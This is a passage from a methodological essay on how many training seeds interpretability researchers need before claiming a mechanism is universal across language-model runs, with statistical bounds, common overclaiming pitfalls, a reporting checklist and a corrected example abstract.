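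Using one run per model size can make gradual improvement look like a threshold. Suppose the true share of successful runs rises steadily over five sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. One run at each size will show a single jump from failure to success 57% of the time. Different studies would place the jump at different sizes, and each could conclude that models suddenly acquire the ability there. Zhao and colleagues saw this on a counting task, where one seed number gave an abrupt improvement with size and another gave a nearly straight line.

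A researcher needs 22 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the smaller group at least twice if that group makes up 20% of runs, and 46 if it makes up 10%. Plotting every run requires no extra training and is more informative than an average at any sample size.

### What recurs and what varies

Training runs tend to differ more when described in finer detail, partly because two networks that match in every component must also match in what the components do together. But the grammar experiments show that runs can differ in the rule they follow as well as in how they carry it out. The table uses the four levels introduced at the start and adds timing, which applies to all four.

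| Level | What recurs | What varies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, familiar inputs | Average accuracy, with a few unstable runs | Individual answers | *PolyPythias*: 10 runs per size |
| Functional, unfamiliar inputs | Success, once the model or its share of relevant data is large enough | Whether a run generalises, near the threshold | Zhao and colleagues: 80 to 250 runs per recipe |
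| Algorithmic | The English question rule, in most six-layer runs | Some runs follow the cruder rule | Zhao and colleagues: 80 runs per recipe |
| Representational | Information about grammar and meaning; probably the overall geometry of the residual stream | The directions that individual units stand for, in image networks | *PolyPythias*: 10 runs per size; Bali and colleagues: 50 or 5 per recipe; Brown and colleagues: pairs of networks |
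| Implementation, heads with a known job | At least one previous-token head and one induction head | Their number, and probably their layer | *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*: 4 runs; Trott: 9 per size |
| Implementation, all heads | Attention patterns in early layers | Attention patterns in middle layers, especially in deeper models | Bali and colleagues: 50 or 5 runs per recipe |
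| Implementation, single neurons | About 1% to 4% of neurons | Most other neurons | Gurnee and colleagues: 5 runs of each GPT-2 size |
| Timing | When previous-token and induction heads form | Small shifts with model size for previous-token heads, and larger ones with batch size and passage length for induction heads | Trott: 9 runs per size; Aoyama and colleagues: 3 per setting |

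## Making and judging claims from few runs

The seed studies with the most runs use small models because large ones cost too much to train repeatedly. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, and one run occupied 16 specialised chips for almost three days. Fifty-nine runs, the minimum for a 95% claim, would occupy the same chips for about six months. Developers often train their models on hundreds of times as many tokens, so almost nobody can repeat those runs.

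### One run per method

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, used three seeds for their main comparisons, in models of up to 3.1 billion weights. They say repeating runs is uncommon at this scale and cite comparisons at one to eight billion weights that ran each method once. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026), a typical case, compares optimizers at three model sizes. It uses three seeds for two optimizers at 1.38 billion weights and one seed for everything else, including every run at 6.44 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained most of their models only once, at sizes from 500 million to 7 billion weights.

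*SPICE* (2026), a study of smaller models, reports using one seed per configuration because its budget went to tuning hyperparameters instead of repeating runs. To indicate the likely noise, it cites another study in which the standard deviation of the loss across four seeds was at most 0.011. If the noise in *SPICE* is similar, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and changing the seed alone would rarely produce a gap above 0.03. A single run per method can therefore be enough to show a large difference in loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to a mechanism that each run either has or lacks, because a single run gives no gap to compare with the noise.

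Some studies measure variation without training on new seeds. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) calls independent seeds computationally impractical and repeats eight runs with the original seed. The losses changed by at most 0.0029, which shows how repeatable a run is but not how much another seed would change it. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) gives confidence intervals for models trained once, and warns that they cover only variation between test requests.

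Two seeds give more evidence than one, but a graph can make that evidence look stronger than it is. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) plots the average of two seeds for its smallest models and shades the range between them. Such a band looks like a confidence interval, but a third run would fall outside it two times in three, because each of the three runs is equally likely to have the middle value.

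### Substitutes for repeating a large run

Researchers who can't repeat a large run can study other networks instead. Each substitute gives a sample of some population, but usually not the one the researchers most want to know about.

#### Smaller models and public suites

Many seeds of a smaller model give a fair sample of what the smaller recipe produces. To make a claim about a larger model, a researcher needs results from several sizes, a trend across them in the share of runs that learn the mechanism, and a reason to expect the trend to continue. Changing the size can make new mechanisms possible; for example, no number of one-layer transformers would reveal an induction head.

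The best support for an extrapolation is a successful prediction at a model size the researcher left out. Marosi and Antal measured how much withholding training signal delays a skill in language models with 60 million to 1 billion weights. From these measurements they predicted the delay for six skills in models with 7 billion weights, with an average error of 0.058 in units of loss. This is good evidence that delays carry over from small models to large ones, but weaker evidence that mechanisms do, since two models could acquire a skill after the same delay and carry it out differently.

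Public suites let researchers study multiple runs without training the models themselves. Besides its own 50 runs, *PolyPythias* lists the 25 BERT models of Sellam and colleagues and a set of ten GPT-2 runs in two sizes. It also mentions ten runs of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, which would be the most useful for questions about scale, but their checkpoints are not public. A suite covers only its own training recipes, and reusing it doesn't add runs. If twenty papers examine the same ten seeds of Pythia-410M, they have still examined only ten runs, and an unusual seed will affect all twenty.

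*PolyPythias* concludes that the stability of small models is a good guide to the stability of larger ones. Its measures of how representations change during training followed very similar curves at all five sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But similar timing alone could produce such correlations, and none of the smaller runs failed like the two outliers at the largest size. A method fitted to any of the smaller sizes except the smallest could recognise these outliers, but researchers first had to train the large models and then apply the method to their checkpoints.

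#### Branches and fine-tuned copies

Branching from a shared checkpoint takes less compute than training each network from scratch. If the branches cover only the last tenth of training, the compute for ten full runs is enough for one full run and 90 branches. The 90 networks are a sample of ways to finish that one run. Branches of a Pythia run from step 5,000, for example, would all inherit its induction heads, which form much earlier. With the same compute, a researcher can learn more about the training recipe from a few branches of each of several source runs.

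Repeated fine-tuning shows some of the ways one base model can turn out after further training. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek fine-tuning runs, accuracy varied widely, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words. Because some properties can vary across seeds much more than others, researchers can't use the spread in accuracy to judge how much a mechanism varies. Agreement between the fine-tuned copies also can't show that a different base model would behave the same way.

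#### Models from different developers

A researcher might find the same mechanism in ten models from ten developers. This result covers differences in architecture and data that a study of one recipe can't, but the formula for the lower bound on *p* doesn't apply because the ten models are not random draws from any population. Trott points out that developers choose which models to build and release for research or commercial reasons, so the available models aren't representative of all possible models.

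Models from different developers also have much in common. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, improves a language model. They used four public mixtures of training data, each with at least 77% of its text from the web. In models with 3 billion weights, the warm-up helped with three of the four mixtures, and with one of those three the gain averaged 1.9 points across ten tests. When the researchers removed the web text from that mixture, leaving only code and mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points. A mechanism that recurs across developers might likewise depend on an ingredient they all use.

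Models from different developers are more useful for finding exceptions. If one of them lacks the mechanism, the claim that all language models have it is false, no matter how the researcher chose the sample.

#### A mathematical derivation

A proof that training must find a certain mechanism would cover every run that meets its assumptions, including runs nobody has done. It is easier to prove what a network could do. For example, McCracken and colleagues proved that a few frequencies are enough for modular addition, but that doesn't prove that training will find a network that uses them.

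Even a derivation that succeeds on one task needs testing on others. Marosi and Antal derived a formula for a skill's delay using two models, one trained with all of the skill's examples and one with none. For escaping check in chess, the formula's typical error in small models was 0.039 logits (units on a logarithmic scale of odds). In other domains, its errors were 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills and 1.7 logits for a skill in an artificial bracket language. A formula of the same form could still describe those skills, but only after the researchers fitted it to the data.

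### Whether larger models need fewer seeds

If larger models converge more, a few seeds might be enough for the largest models, where each run costs the most. The Platonic representation hypothesis suggests such a trend, and some evidence from seed studies supports it. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the share of runs that learned to handle longer numbers rose with model size. Trott found that previous-token heads developed more similarly in pairs of larger Pythia models than in pairs of smaller ones.

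Trott's result is less precise than it looks because the analysis treats all 630 pairs of runs as separate observations, although they come from only 36 runs and four model sizes. The measure may also favour larger models, because their attention to the previous token rises higher and more steeply, so random fluctuations have less effect on the correlation between two curves.

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one comparison at 3 billion weights with three seeds, and the average gains from the warm-up were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. They suggest that large training batches, which make each update less noisy, may explain this consistency. If so, a small model trained with large batches might be equally consistent, and model size would not be the cause.

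Other results suggest that larger models don't always converge. Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Bali and colleagues found that the least stable attention heads in deeper models were less stable than those in shallower ones. The accuracy of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's model varied widely between runs, even though it had 35 billion weights and every run started from the same base. Because each study measures something different, they don't establish that large models diverge, but they do show that models can converge in one respect without converging in another.

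The argument also infers the mechanism share, *p*, from average similarity. Suppose nine in ten runs of a large model are nearly identical and the tenth uses another algorithm, while all runs of a small model use one algorithm with many small variations. The large model's runs could have the higher average similarity, even though *p* would be 90% for the large model and 100% for the small one.

A better case for using fewer seeds would start with estimates of *p* itself at several sizes. Researchers could then check the trend with a few large runs. Five large runs would almost certainly reveal a fall in *p* to 50%, but would more often than not miss a fall to 90%.

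### How small samples lead to overclaiming

Showing one "representative" seed is the simplest way to claim too much. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes how a competition team fine-tuned a model on training sets of different sizes, always with seed 42. The error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the set grew, and one step in this trend was statistically significant across the test items. When the team repeated every size with three new seeds, the average error rates were all between 3.9% and 4.1%, which showed that the trend had come from the seed. A diagram of the circuit in a "representative" network carries the same risk, unless the researcher chose the network by a stated rule and shows the others in an appendix.

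Dropping failed runs makes a recipe look more reliable. Suppose a team looks for a circuit in ten runs of Pythia-410M and finds it in all but the two outliers. If the team sets those two aside as bad seeds, it has eight agreeing runs out of eight and a lower bound of 69% on the share of runs that have the circuit. Counting them makes the result eight out of ten and lowers the bound to 49%, which is too low to claim that most runs have the circuit.

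A researcher who keeps training until several runs in a row agree will eventually get such a streak. Suppose they stop as soon as five runs in a row have the mechanism, and treat all earlier runs as a pilot study. If 70% of runs have the mechanism, this takes 16 or 17 runs on average. If only half do, it takes about 62. The paper would report five out of five in both cases. With the sequential test described earlier, a researcher can also stop at any time, but has to count every run from the first.

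A researcher who chooses the level of description after seeing the results has several chances to find agreement. Trott lists five ways components of two models might correspond: their function, their position, when they develop, how they relate to other components and where they lie in the space of possible weights. If five runs have a 20% chance of agreeing by luck on each of these, independently of the others, they have a 67% chance of agreeing on at least one. The researcher can report any agreement they find, but should call it exploratory and test it on new runs.

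Tuning the recipe until one mechanism appears has a similar effect. If a researcher tries ten recipes with three seeds each, and every recipe produces the mechanism in 70% of runs, there is a 98% chance that at least one recipe will produce it in all three. Reporting only that recipe would make a lucky choice look like a reliable result. Tuning on a single seed can mislead even when the aim is only to lower the loss. In one of Hu and colleagues' comparisons, a higher learning rate did better on the seed they tuned on, but a lower one did better on the average of three seeds. The difference was tiny, and they used the three-seed average. After tuning for a mechanism, a researcher should discard the tuning runs and train new ones with the chosen recipe.

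Counting pairs, heads or checkpoints as runs inflates the sample size without adding draws from the population. Yamaguchi and colleagues called an improvement stable if its mean over six checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation. By that rule, the warm-up stably improved how well their 3-billion-parameter model repeated a list from earlier in the text. They then trained with two more seeds.

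| Seed | Change in loss on the repeated list (negative is better) | Standard deviation across checkpoints | Stable improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.073 | 0.024 | Yes |
| 2 | +0.014 | 0.022 | No, slightly worse |
| 3 | −0.040 | 0.044 | No |

With the three seeds as the sample, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to +0.08, so this set-up alone can't show whether the warm-up helps. Yamaguchi and colleagues base their conclusion on a wider set of separate runs, in which the same score improved for all 12 combinations of model size and training data they tried.

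### Many runs or one model in depth

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman and colleagues argue for studying mechanisms across training and across seeds. The title refers to film crews who leave mistakes for editors to correct. The paper says AI researchers do the same when they patch a finished model's behaviour without asking why training produced it. An explanation of the training process can apply to every model the process produces, rather than to one set of weights.

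Some neurons in image networks respond to a single class of picture, and they looked like a promising way to understand how the networks worked. Later research found that these neurons harmed performance, and a further study explained them as leftovers from an early stage of training. A description of the finished network was accurate about what the neurons responded to but misleading about their importance.

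They also argue that variation across seeds shows which level of description to use. If a different neuron does the job in each run, "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a chance result of one run, and a scientific theory should describe what stays the same across runs. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, adjust a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property. All three require some knowledge of how often a training recipe leads to a given result.

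Many questions concern only one model. Millions of people may use a single trained network, and if it gives dangerous advice, its developer needs to know how that network works, not what 59 retrained versions would have done. That network is the whole population of interest, so no other runs need to be sampled. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a particular model's answer is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for its product, but they consider it limited as science. Trott agrees that generalisation doesn't matter to someone who wants only to characterise one model, but thinks most interpretability research aims at general conclusions.

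Close study of one network also makes larger studies possible, because researchers have to find a mechanism before they can count how many runs have it. Finding it can be too slow to repeat on dozens of networks. Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition gave later researchers a specific algorithm to look for in hundreds of other networks.

The two positions are compatible if the claim is no broader than the evidence. A paper on one network should name that network in its title and abstract, not only in the limitations section. Its conclusions apply only to the version studied, so anyone who relies on them for safety has to repeat the analysis when the developer retrains the model.

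### Wording for a given number of runs

The wordings below apply to studies in which every run has the mechanism. They assume that the runs are independent and use the same recipe, and that the researcher named the mechanism in advance and has a reliable method for detecting it.

| Agreeing runs | Lower bound on *p* | Supported wording | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | "The network we trained uses this mechanism. We do not know how common it is." | "This recipe learns the mechanism." |
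| 5 | 55% | "All five runs had the mechanism, which is evidence that most runs of this recipe do." | "The mechanism forms reliably." |
| 20 | 86% | "All 20 runs had the mechanism. Up to about one run in seven could still lack it." | "Nearly all runs have the mechanism." |
| 60 | 95% | "With 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs of this recipe have the mechanism." | "The mechanism forms whatever the seed." |
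| 300 | 99% | "With 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs of this recipe have the mechanism." | "The mechanism is universal in transformers." |

If the first run suggested the mechanism, it doesn't count as evidence for it, so five runs leave only four, too few to support a claim about most runs. The claims given for 60 and 300 runs still hold with one run fewer.

### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a universality claim if the paper reports the following:

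1. The equivalence criterion, including any threshold, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the networks.
2. The recipe, and which sources of randomness varied between runs.
3. How the researchers arrived at the mechanism, and which run suggested it if one did.
4. How many runs they started, how many learned the task, how many they tested and how many had the mechanism.
5. The planned number of runs, the rule for stopping and any departure from either.
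6. Every recipe they tried, and whether they trained new seeds after choosing one.
7. An interval or lower bound that counts runs, with any runs that share a checkpoint grouped together.
8. How often the detection method gives the same verdict on one network, and its error rates on networks with known mechanisms.
9. A null baseline for every similarity score.
10. The result for each run, including failed and borderline ones.
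11. The models to which the claim doesn't apply.

Of these items, only new seeds after tuning and, in some cases, networks with known mechanisms require extra training. The fourth item is the most informative for its length, because "the circuit appeared in 12 models" could describe 12 runs out of 12 or 12 out of 40.

### A corrected abstract

Suppose a team trains a four-layer transformer to check whether brackets balance. The first run learns the task, and the team finds a circuit in it that tracks how deeply the brackets are nested. The team then does 13 more training runs. Two never learn the task, ten have the circuit, and one solves the task in another way. The team also trains one larger model, which has the circuit. The left column of the table gives an abstract that such a team might write.

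| Original | Corrected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We show that transformers learn a universal circuit for matching brackets." | "We estimate how often one four-layer recipe produces a circuit that matches brackets by tracking their depth." | The runs all come from one recipe, and one successful run lacks the circuit. |
| "We identify the circuit in a representative network." | "We found the circuit in our first run and tested for it in 13 new runs." | Nothing shows that the first run is typical, and it can't count as evidence for a mechanism it suggested. |
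| "Apart from one outlier, it appears in every successfully trained model." | "Of the 13 new runs, 11 learned the task and ten of those had the circuit (91%, 95% interval 59% to 99.8%). As a share of all 13, this is 77% (46% to 95%)." | The exception and the failed runs belong in the count. |
| "Internal activity is highly similar across 66 comparisons (mean CKA 0.91, p < 0.001)." | "The 12 successful networks had a mean CKA of 0.91 (0.84 to 0.95, resampling runs), against 0.62 for untrained networks." | The 66 pairs come from 12 runs, and the score means little without a baseline. |
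| "The circuit is robust to scale." | "One run of a model with ten times as many weights also had the circuit, so it can form at that size." | One run can't show how often it forms. |
| "Findings from one network can therefore be trusted to hold for others." | "We did not test other recipes, and we do not know how the exceptional run solves the task." | The study gives no evidence about other tasks, circuits or recipes. |
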